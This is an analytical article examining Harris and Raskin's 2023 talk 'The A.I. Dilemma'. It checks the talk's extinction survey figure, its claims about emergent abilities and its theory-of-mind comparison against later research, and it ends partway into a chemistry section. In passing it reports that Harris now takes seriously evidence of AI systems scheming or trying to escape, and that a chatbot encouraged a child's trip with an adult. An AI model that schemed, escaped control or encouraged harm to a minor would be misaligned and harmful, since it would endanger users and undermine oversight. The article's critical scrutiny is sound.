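# Criticism of Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's AI warnings and their accuracy

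## What Harris and Raskin claimed in 2023

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin are American technologists who campaign for changes in how companies design and release digital products. In March 2023 they gave a talk, The A.I. Dilemma, in which they warned that companies were racing to release AI systems to the public before anyone knew what those systems could do. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The video drew millions of views. Critics objected to the extinction figure, to the pair's account of what AI could do, and to the publicity such warnings give the companies they target.

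Harris worked at Google, which had bought his start-up. In 2013 he sent colleagues a slide deck about the company's responsibility for its users' attention. The deck spread through the company and led to a job as design ethicist, he recalled in a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Raskin has worked since 2017 on the Earth Species Project, which is trying to decode animal communication with AI. In 2018 the two men and Randima Fernando started the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, according to NBC News's *The tech watchdog that raised alarms about social media*. Harris and Raskin are best known from The Social Dilemma, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media released in September 2020. It won two Emmys and reached more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*.

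### How the talk came about

Harris says the talk originated in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) in April 2026 that acquaintances inside the AI companies had called him to say that a large jump in capability was coming, that governments were not ready, and that competition between the companies was out of control (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He told another podcaster, Chris Williamson, that the callers had in mind GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released (separate transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

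Harris and Raskin then interviewed people in the field and turned what they heard into slides. In the 2026 account they spoke to "the top 100 people in AI", but in the talk itself Harris mentioned dozens of phone calls. The talk did not identify these people, so outsiders cannot judge how well they represented the field. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology's notes to the podcast version, described the slides as a translation of insiders' concerns and said the pair had shown them to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

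Harris and Raskin gave the version of the talk that became famous on 9 March 2023, at a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later, so the talk's examples come from an earlier generation of models. The Center for Humane Technology released the podcast on 24 March and the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), on 5 April. In the video's description, it encouraged viewers to call their political representatives and ask for hearings on AI risk. Harris and Raskin gave the talk again that May in a Summit session at sea, *Center for Humane Technology Co-Founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin* (2023), and also presented it at the Aspen Ideas Festival as *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). The Center has since counted 3.6 million views. In its retrospective page, *The AI Dilemma*, it also credits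 the talk with informing briefings to governors and galvanising safety teams inside the companies, though it offers no evidence for the second claim.

### The argument

Raskin opened the case with what the pair called three rules of technology, according to the full transcript from The Singju Post. The rules are that a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities, that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate. To illustrate the first rule, he said that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market, and that the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to work one out almost from nothing.

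The other two rules describe what economists call a collective action problem. A company that holds back a product to test it loses users to a company that does not. Each might prefer a slower pace, but none can slow down alone. The argument assumes only competition, a product whose effects its makers cannot foresee, and a society that finds it hard to withdraw the product later. It does not assume bad intentions or an AI system with goals of its own. Harris said that the companies were in the race because they were caught in it, and Raskin added that he and Harris were not speaking as adversaries.

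Harris and Raskin used social media as their example. Feeds on TikTok and YouTube run on a simple kind of AI that predicts what will keep each person watching. Harris called this humanity's "first contact" with AI and said that humanity lost. In their account, companies set the software to maximise engagement, and competition for attention pushed each company towards whatever held people longest. The public discussed the benefits, such as giving everyone a voice, or treated addiction and disinformation as separate problems, and overlooked the competition that was causing them. By the time the harm was clear, they said, journalism, elections and teenage friendships all depended on the platforms. They called this entanglement. Their warnings about AI were urgent because they thought rules were possible before a technology became entangled with society but very hard to impose afterwards.

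Harris and Raskin's argument depends heavily on the social media example, but they gave little evidence for it. Harris listed shortened attention spans, polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy" among the results of social media without citing a study for any of them, and the reference list the Center posted with the video includes nothing on the subject. Researchers still disagree about how much of this damage social media caused. A listener who doubts the example can still accept that AI companies are in a race, but has less reason to expect that race to cause similar damage.

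"Second contact" was the arrival of generative models, which produce text, images and sound. Raskin called these "creation AI" and the older systems, which only selected content, "curation AI." He traced the change to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer learns by predicting the missing or next piece of a sequence, which need not be made of words. Researchers could break images, sound, brain scans or DNA into pieces and treat them all as kinds of language. Fields that once had separate textbooks began to share one method, so an advance in one could help the others.

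Raskin said the new systems had no common name and proposed "generative large language multi-modal models", or GLLMM, which the pair pronounced "Gollem". The name is a pun on the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life. Harris used "Gollem-class AIs" to mean that the systems acquired capacities nobody had deliberately built in, like a golem gaining powers its maker never gave it. He was not saying that they had minds or goals, or that they were acting on their own in the world.

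The pair drew two reasons from this to expect a worse outcome than with social media. First, if abilities appear unplanned, a company cannot list everything its model can do before releasing it. Harris and Raskin gave several examples of abilities that, they said, researchers had found only after the model's public release. Second, AI can help to improve AI, for instance by generating its own training data, whereas, as Raskin put it, "nukes don't make stronger nukes". Yet companies were releasing the new systems faster than the old ones. Harris compared the time each product took to reach 100 million users: four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half for Instagram and two months for ChatGPT. He also expected chatbot makers to compete for intimacy, each trying to become a person's closest confidant, where social media companies had competed for attention. Snapchat had just put a chatbot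 at the top of its users' lists of friends. Raskin, posing as a 13-year-old, told it about a planned trip with someone 18 years older, and it responded with encouragement.

### What they asked for

Harris and Raskin's main request was modest compared with their warnings. Harris said the safety specialists they had consulted wanted companies to selectively slow the public release of large language models. He ruled out a halt to research and said explicitly that the aim was not to stop anyone building AI. He compared AI to medicines and aircraft, which companies must test before selling. He argued that if engineers do not know what a system can do, regulators should presume it unsafe until its makers show otherwise. This would shift the burden of proof to companies from citizens, who at present have to demonstrate harm.

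Raskin added two measures that others had suggested to him and Harris. One was a "know your customer" rule, which would require developers to establish who was receiving a model before handing it over. The other would make companies liable for damage done by their leaked models, much as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket. He had in mind a language model that Facebook had released to researchers about two weeks before, after a perfunctory check, and that someone had leaked onto the open internet within days.

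Harris anticipated the objection that the United States would lose to China if it slowed AI development. He argued that reckless release would itself weaken the United States, because a democracy with an incoherent public culture does not function. He also said the Chinese government was wary of chatbots it could not control and was not releasing them widely at home. He and Raskin added that Chinese developers followed American work closely and gained most from openly released models, so holding models back would slow those developers too.

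Harris and Raskin cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments had agreed to limit testing and only nine countries had acquired the bomb. They wanted the heads of the AI companies, safety experts and civic figures to hold a televised discussion, like the debate that followed The Day After, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Harris admitted that the comparison made their chances look better than they were, because nuclear weapons need uranium, which few can obtain, while AI is more like calculus, "available to everyone". This is a real difficulty for the proposal, since an agreement among a few large companies can delay their own products but does nothing about a model that strangers have already copied. Harris told the audience that he and Raskin did not know the full answer.

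### Extinction at both ends

Harris gave the extinction figure within minutes of starting and again near the end, both times using the image of passengers boarding an aeroplane whose engineers think it may crash. The figure is even more prominent in the video, which, in the transcript that circulates as the Center for Humane Technology's *The Ai Dilemma*, opens with a short excerpt before Wozniak speaks. In it, Harris compares the moment to a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944 and then gives the figure. The Center also listed the figure first among the takeaways in its podcast notes.

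In between, the speakers said that extinction was not their subject. "It's not the AGI apocalypse," Harris said, referring to artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any mental work that people can. Raskin explained that the phrase meant an AI becoming smarter than humans, starting to improve itself, and carrying out some careless instruction with fatal results. He called this "a significant and real concern" and set it aside. They went on to describe dangers that involve people misusing AI or companies releasing it carelessly: scams with cloned voices, automated hacking, mass persuasion, and children confiding in chatbots.

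The talk's best-known sentence concerns a danger that the talk does not argue for. The choice is defensible, because the figure is a sign that the people closest to the technology are uneasy, and a listener may reasonably want caution on those grounds whatever the exact danger. But the talk's claims are independent of one another. The case about the race could hold even if the figure were wrong, and an accurate figure would not support what the pair said about voice cloning or elections.

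Harris and Raskin presented the claims in much the same way in the other two main outlets that month. On 22 March they spoke to Lester Holt on NBC Nightly News. Raskin cited the survey behind the figure and, when Holt asked for his own view, said he did not know. Harris focused on what he called a "race to recklessness". When asked whether one chief executive could pause, he agreed that it was unrealistic and said the companies would have to act together. Hummel (2023) reported in *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I* that Harris also took the warning to Fox News.

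Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed with an essay in the New York Times on 24 March, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They opened with the aeroplane analogy, then argued that law, money, religion and politics all depend on language, so a machine that masters language can manipulate all of them. They asked world leaders to gain time to upgrade "our 19th-century institutions".

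### How Harris has described the talk since

Loss of control has become central to Harris's case. In his April 2025 TED talk, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), he said he had once been very sceptical of stories about AI systems that scheme or try to escape, but that recent evidence had changed his mind. He now presents the 2023 talk as an exercise in foresight. He told Sam Harris that it "tried to show that we could predict the future", and the Center cites it as proof of an ability to "see around corners". He also boasted in the Sam Harris interview that literally everything they had predicted came true, but he was referring to their predictions about social media, not the AI talk. The race has remained his main explanation, and he was still making that case to Democracy Now!, in *The AI Doc* (2026), that October.

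### Three disputes

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa raised all the main objections in a thread on 25 March 2023, the day after the Times essay appeared, though he praised much of what it proposed. Giansiracusa (2023) objected to the essay's extinction figure because aircraft engineers work from well-understood physics and data, whereas researchers' estimates of an AI catastrophe are "just made-up numbers". He also said the essay confused fluent language with the power to manipulate people, which would require a chatbot to know what effect its words had. Finally, he called the essay's hype free advertising for the technology companies. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had named this problem "criti-hype" in 2021, and an academic panel made the same complaint about The AI Doc, a documentary in which Harris and Raskin appear, in Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026).

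## Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

The extinction figure comes from 81 people's answers to one question in an email survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in the summer of 2022. The Center for Humane Technology's website, much as Harris did on stage, attributed the possible extinction to humans' "inability to control AI". Mathias Sundin quoted that wording to dispute it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. The New York Times essay attributed the estimate to "over 700 top academics and researchers" and described it as a chance of extinction from future AI systems in general. The website's and the essay's versions match different survey questions, which got different answers.

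### Where the figure came from

AI Impacts randomly chose half of the researchers who had published at the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and emailed the roughly 4,271 whose addresses it could find. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. Three of the survey's questions relate to extinction.

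| Question | What AI Impacts asked about | People answering | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes | The long-run effect on humanity, assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst of five options was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% (another 25% gave zero) |
| General question | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% | Under half |
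| Control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result | 162 | 10% | 50% (81 people) |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, reports how many people answered. The median of the 149 answers to the general question was 5%, so at most 74 people, or under half, can have given 10% or more.

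Harris was therefore quoting the control question, and he reported its share correctly. The dispute is over whether those 162 people represent "AI researchers" and whether they answered the question he described.

### Few answers and many silences

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who fact-checked the claim in 2023, pointed out that only 81 people had put the chance at 10% or more. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, took up the point in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, arguing that it was a stretch to treat 81 people, some of them students, as representing half of a field of hundreds of thousands.

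A small sample makes an estimate noisy. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 162, that is 0.077, or about 8 percentage points. If everyone who took the survey had seen the control question, the share giving 10% or more would probably have been between 42% and 58%, so "about half" is a fair description of the people who took part.

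Sundin went further, dividing 162 by the 4,271 people invited to conclude that the question had a 4% response rate. This is a mistake because most participants never saw the question. AI Impacts showed it to a random subset, and Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Random assignment makes the group smaller but no less typical of the participants, so the only drawback is the 8-point margin of error. The relevant response rate is the 17% of invited people who took part, though a strict critic could lower that to about 13% by counting only the 536 who finished the survey.

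Even a 17% response rate leaves the views of most invited researchers unknown. Suppose that half of the 738 participants, or 369 people, would have given 10% or more on the control question. If none of the 3,533 non-respondents shared that view, the true share among everyone invited was 369 out of 4,271, or 9%. If all of them did, it was 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to make the headline wrong. If 30% of non-respondents would have said 10% or more, the share for everyone invited would have been about 33%. Non-response bias is a much bigger worry than the small number of answers, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not remove it.

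People who choose to take part can differ a lot from people who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered almost the same question as the general one put to AI researchers. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The two groups also differed in other ways, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

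AI Impacts invited named researchers and did not mention risk in its invitations, so respondents had less chance to select themselves, though some still did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions in the 2023 version and declined because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who email to ask for more work. Refusals like hers bias the results only if busy people hold different views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may also attract researchers who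 are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which could make the figures too low.

Margaret Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. NeurIPS and ICML authors are a reasonable choice for a survey of people who build machine learning systems, but they are one part of AI research, and the talk's phrase "AI researchers" covered all of it.

### A more alarming question, and a missing phrase

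Sundin accused Harris and others of choosing the question with the higher estimate. The choice is awkward for them because that question, about losing control of AI, is the narrower one. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Katja Grace, who led the survey, called the result "weirdly more" than the general one in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

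Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce the difference. AI Impacts suggested it came from chance, or from a known bias that makes a specific, vivid story seem likelier than the broader possibility that includes it. Round numbers also exaggerate the difference. When many people answer 5% or 10% and the middle of the group falls near the boundary, a few answers can double the median. In the 2023 survey the two medians were again 5% and 10%, but the shares giving 10% or more were 47% and 51%, a gap small enough for chance to explain. Harris cited a share, not a median, and the question on "extremely bad" outcomes had also produced 48%, so using that question instead would have weakened his claim only slightly.

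In the talk, he shortened AI Impacts' question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction alone. A respondent might have given 10% while thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs. That would be a catastrophe, but unlike a plane crash that kills everyone on board, it would leave survivors. Nobody can tell from the data how much of each answer referred to literal extinction.

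Weiss-Blatt found the word "disempowerment" too vague to be useful and noted that the question had no time limit, so an answer of 10% could refer to this century or to the next thousand years. AI Impacts tested this in 2023 by adding "within the next 100 years" to one version of the general question. The median answer stayed at 5%, and 41% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 47% without the limit. Respondents were evidently worried mostly about the coming century.

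The talk also left out the survey's optimistic results. On the question about long-run effects, respondents gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely good" outcome and 14% to an "extremely bad" one. Sundin counted 110 people who put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or higher, and 50 who did so for an extremely bad one. He joked that you could just as well announce that AI researchers see a 50% chance of paradise. A speaker warning about a danger doesn't have to list the benefits, but an audience that hears only about extinction will think the respondents were more pessimistic than they were.

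### Who paid for the survey

Weiss-Blatt argued that nobody should trust the survey because of the people behind it, and compared the team to an anti-vaccine activist researching vaccine safety. Grace had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". AI Impacts was financially sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe. Its other funders included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on existential risk. The FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had pledged up to $250,000 for the survey before the exchange went bankrupt.

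The funding is a good reason to scrutinise which questions AI Impacts asked and how it worded them. It is weaker evidence against the answers, because AI Impacts published its anonymised data and Weiss-Blatt used that data for her own analysis. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated October 2025, that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce non-response bias. She had also sent the 2022 invitations under various logos and affiliations, and the combinations of logos drew similar response rates. She acknowledged that this trial was informal, but it gives no sign that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's name attracted many sympathisers.

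Weiss-Blatt called on the New York Times to correct the essay, and on Time magazine to correct an article by the physicist Max Tegmark that made the same claim. It is unclear whether either publication made the correction, or whether Harris and Raskin withdrew the figure.

### The 2023 rerun and Grace's replies

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, seven months after the talk. It wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two, offered each $50, and heard from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 51% came from the control question, which 661 people answered this time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The 38% came from the question on "extremely bad" outcomes, down from 48% in 2022. Researchers from the four added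 venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the narrow choice of conferences probably did not distort the 2022 result much.

The rerun resolves the complaint about small numbers, and its publication in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research resolves Weiss-Blatt's remark that no peer-reviewed journal had accepted the survey, but the views of the other 85% are still unknown.

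Grace's best evidence on that comes from a question about how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She looked only at those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote fears of extinction. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of all respondents said they had been particularly interested in the subject, so activists cannot be producing the median.

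This is a good argument for the 5% median, but it gives less support to Harris's claim, which is about the share at 10% or more. It also relies on the 2023 survey, where Grace showed that few people quit at the extinction questions, since 95% of those who started the survey finished it. In 2022 only 73% did. The 50% on the control question would fall to about 36% if everyone who dropped out in 2022 would have answered below 10%, and rise to about 64% if they would all have answered 10% or more.

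Grace conceded that experts' predictions are inconsistent when the wording changes, that it is unclear which terrible outcomes respondents had in mind, and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She wrote that there was little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She argued for collecting them anyway because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. The evidence for that narrower point is strong, since even on the most sceptical reading, hundreds of published researchers gave 10% or more.

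AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace said the results were "coming soon", but people betting on them in Manifold's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) were still waiting in March 2026.

### What other surveys found

Surveys by other groups tend to show less concern, though none used quite the same question. In a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences, respondents gave a median 2% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Grace and colleagues cite both surveys and a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. The tournament question covered only extinction and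 set a deadline, which may account for some of the difference.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The University College London team argued that asking for probabilities of extinction hides the variety of scientists' concerns. Their response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the number of answers the team analysed.

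These results do not contradict AI Impacts' figures, because a person can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about fraud. But someone who really expected a 10% chance of extinction would presumably mention it first. The low figure suggests that many researchers who write "10%" on a form do not hold that belief the way they hold the beliefs that guide their work. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, cautioned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% was not the full story, since a further 4% worried about controlling future AI.

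The survey answers match the rest of the talk better than its most famous sentence, the one about extinction. Most of the talk was about scams, persuasion and careless release, which are close to researchers' top concerns. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Researchers' opinions may also have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions are too different to compare directly, and supporting a slowdown does not imply a particular estimate of the chance of extinction.

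### The aeroplane

Harris compared AI researchers to aircraft engineers, but as Giansiracusa pointed out at the time, the researchers have no stress tests, flight data or accident records to draw on when they estimate the chance of extinction. Their estimates also vary widely, which suggests that they are not working from the same evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the 2023 general question ran from 0% to 70%.

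The surveyed researchers' other forecasts give little reason for confidence in their extinction estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. It asked others nearly the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and noted that AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers. Grace's result about respondents who had hardly considered the subject rebuts the charge that activists captured the survey. But a passenger would give little weight to a crash estimate from engineers who had barely thought about crashes, and the same result is therefore another reason to doubt the extinction estimates.

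Sundin added that there was no plane, since nobody in 2023 knew how to build an AI that could take over. In Sundin's view, asking about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This point has weakened because the median date for the first general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. But there is still no accident record for an AI that could take over.

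The image does support a more modest conclusion. If the builders of a plane could not say whether the chance of a crash was zero or 70%, a sensible passenger would wait until they knew. That is close to what Harris asked for when he said that companies should have to show their systems were safe. This argument relies on the risk being unknown, so it does not depend on experts having measured it at 10%.

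In March 2023 Harris could have said, "About half of the machine learning researchers who answered one survey question gave at least a 10% chance that we will fail to control advanced AI and that this will lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Only 17% of the researchers invited took part, and the typical answer to a broader question was 5%." With the 2023 data, he could replace "about half" with "between 38% and 51%, depending on the question".

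## Which claims about AI's abilities and effects held up

Most of the talk concerned what AI could already do and what it would soon do. It is fair to judge Harris and Raskin's factual claims by the research published by March 2023, and their predictions by what happened afterwards. Some claims that the research didn't support at the time later came true, but that doesn't make the evidence the speakers gave for them any stronger.

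### Sudden arithmetic and Persian

Raskin told the audience that language models fail at arithmetic as they grow until "at some point, boom", they can do it. He said the same about answering questions in Persian and added, "No one knows why." Both examples appear in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues. The survey calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The score of Google's LaMDA rose sharply at 68 billion. Scores for answering questions in Persian jumped at around the same size.

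Harris backed this up by quoting Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, on the lack of "compelling explanations" for such abilities. The quote comes from the same survey, which Dean wrote with 15 others. Harris and Raskin were therefore reporting published science, but they left out the partial explanations that Wei and colleagues suggested immediately afterward. A problem with several steps may require a model with enough layers to carry them out, and a scoring rule that accepts only perfect answers may hide steady improvement.

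Raskin also made the Persian result sound stranger than it was. He said researchers had trained the models to answer questions only in English, but Wei and colleagues describe models that received no extra training for the task and saw two worked examples before each question.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the point about scoring into a full reply later in 2023. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are small pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If each token has probability *p* of being right, and the errors are independent, an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability *p* to the power *L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For a five-token answer, the two measures behave very differently:

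| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

If only perfect answers get credit, the score barely changes between the first two rows, even though the model's accuracy on each token more than doubles. The score then rises sharply. Counting wrong tokens instead shows steady progress throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors in real answers are not independent, but the pattern matched the published curves.

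They then rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting the edits needed to correct them, and the jumps became gradual improvements. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that includes the arithmetic and Persian tasks. More than 92% had appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

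The reply explains the jumps in arithmetic better than those in Persian. Wei and colleagues had already noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, including the Persian one, so the length of the answers cannot fully explain them. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that multiple-choice scoring creates its own jump, because a model scores zero on a question until it rates the right option as most likely. When they gave LaMDA credit for the probability it assigned to the right option, its jumps on the tasks they examined disappeared.

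*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported that performance on two large exams still began to rise sharply at a certain point in training, even with scores based on probabilities. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also questioned whether counting edits measures arithmetic at all. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. However, they also describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of models on twelve tests and found gradual, uneven gains on all of them.

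Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The share of successful models rose fairly smoothly with size, although any one series of models could show a sudden jump. The same split appeared when they retrained part of a real language model 80 times, and it remained when they scored by probabilities. On this account, the jump in a single model is real, but the chance of it happening changes gradually with size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

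Raskin's claim was therefore a fair report of the leading view in March 2023, but he stated it with too much certainty. Schaeffer's reply matters most for what a company could do about the problem. A developer that tracks only perfect answers may be surprised by a new ability, but tracking partial progress gives some warning. That weakens Harris's further claim that there is "no way to know" what else a model can do, although it does not help a developer that never thought to test for the ability.

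### The mind of a nine-year-old

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Raskin said that GPT had none in 2018 and had reached "almost the strategy level of a nine-year-old" by November 2022. His figures match those in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski posted a month before the talk.

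Kosinski tested the models on two kinds of story that psychologists use to test children's theory of mind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, and the child has to realise that Sam will expect chocolate. In the other, someone moves a cat while its owner is out, and the child has to say where the owner will look. Assistants who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each kind, to reduce the chance that the stories were in the models' training data. To pass a story, a model had to correctly answer six questions about it and its mirror image. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 passed 70% of the stories, which Kosinski compared to a seven-year-old's performance, and the November version passed 93%, which he compared to a nine-year-old's.

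Raskin got the ages right but misdescribed what they measured. Predicting one mistaken belief in a short story takes much less skill than strategising as a nine-year-old can. Harris built on the comparison by asking the audience to imagine training a nine-year-old like a dog and then leaving the room. He added that there was "no research" on keeping AI well behaved in the longer term, but later in the talk he said that people building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to one, which implies that some people were doing such research.

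Contrary evidence was also available before the talk. In February 2023, Ullman tested the same model on slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read the label, and when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. On a second, indirect question about the transparent bag, the model correctly favoured popcorn.

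Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, one would naturally suspect that it memorised answers and never learned to multiply. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) proposed a narrower explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who can see into a container knows what is in it. A model with some elements of theory of mind could therefore fail Ullman's stories because it misunderstood transparent bags, but it would still not be reasoning like a typical nine-year-old.

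Kosinski's own estimate fell too. After GPT-4 came out, Kosinski revised the paper and reported that the November 2022 model passed 90% of the tests, the level of seven-year-olds. The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), added stories to each test in which the character's belief was true, so a model could not pass by always predicting a mistake. The November 2022 model passed 20% of these tests. GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

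Newer models do far better. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows, and beat them on the questions with six layers. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used repeated games against computer opponents instead of stories. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to increasingly sophisticated opponents better than the human players did. In a game where an employee tries to anticipate an inspector, GPT-5 did about as well as people, while the other models did worse. Prompting the other models to predict the opponent's move raised all their scores, but only GPT-4.1 reached the human level.

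The progress is uneven. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of identical models to choose the same word from a list without communicating, while varying what each was told about the other's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly when at least one model was told the other's profession, but struggled when neither was, unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most of the 14 models tested did much worse than Gemini, though Gemini may have had an advantage because it had also generated the word lists.

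Raskin's claim was wrong when he made it, because one set of results with a published rebuttal was not enough to support it. The claim was also early. Some later models do show the strategic ability he described, but GPT-5's success in 2025 is not evidence of what GPT-3.5 could do in 2022.

### "Taught themselves" chemistry

Harris said that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and that researchers had discovered this only the week before. He said ChatGPT was better at this chemistry than many AI systems built for it, and that its release had given 100 million people the ability to make a chemical weapon.

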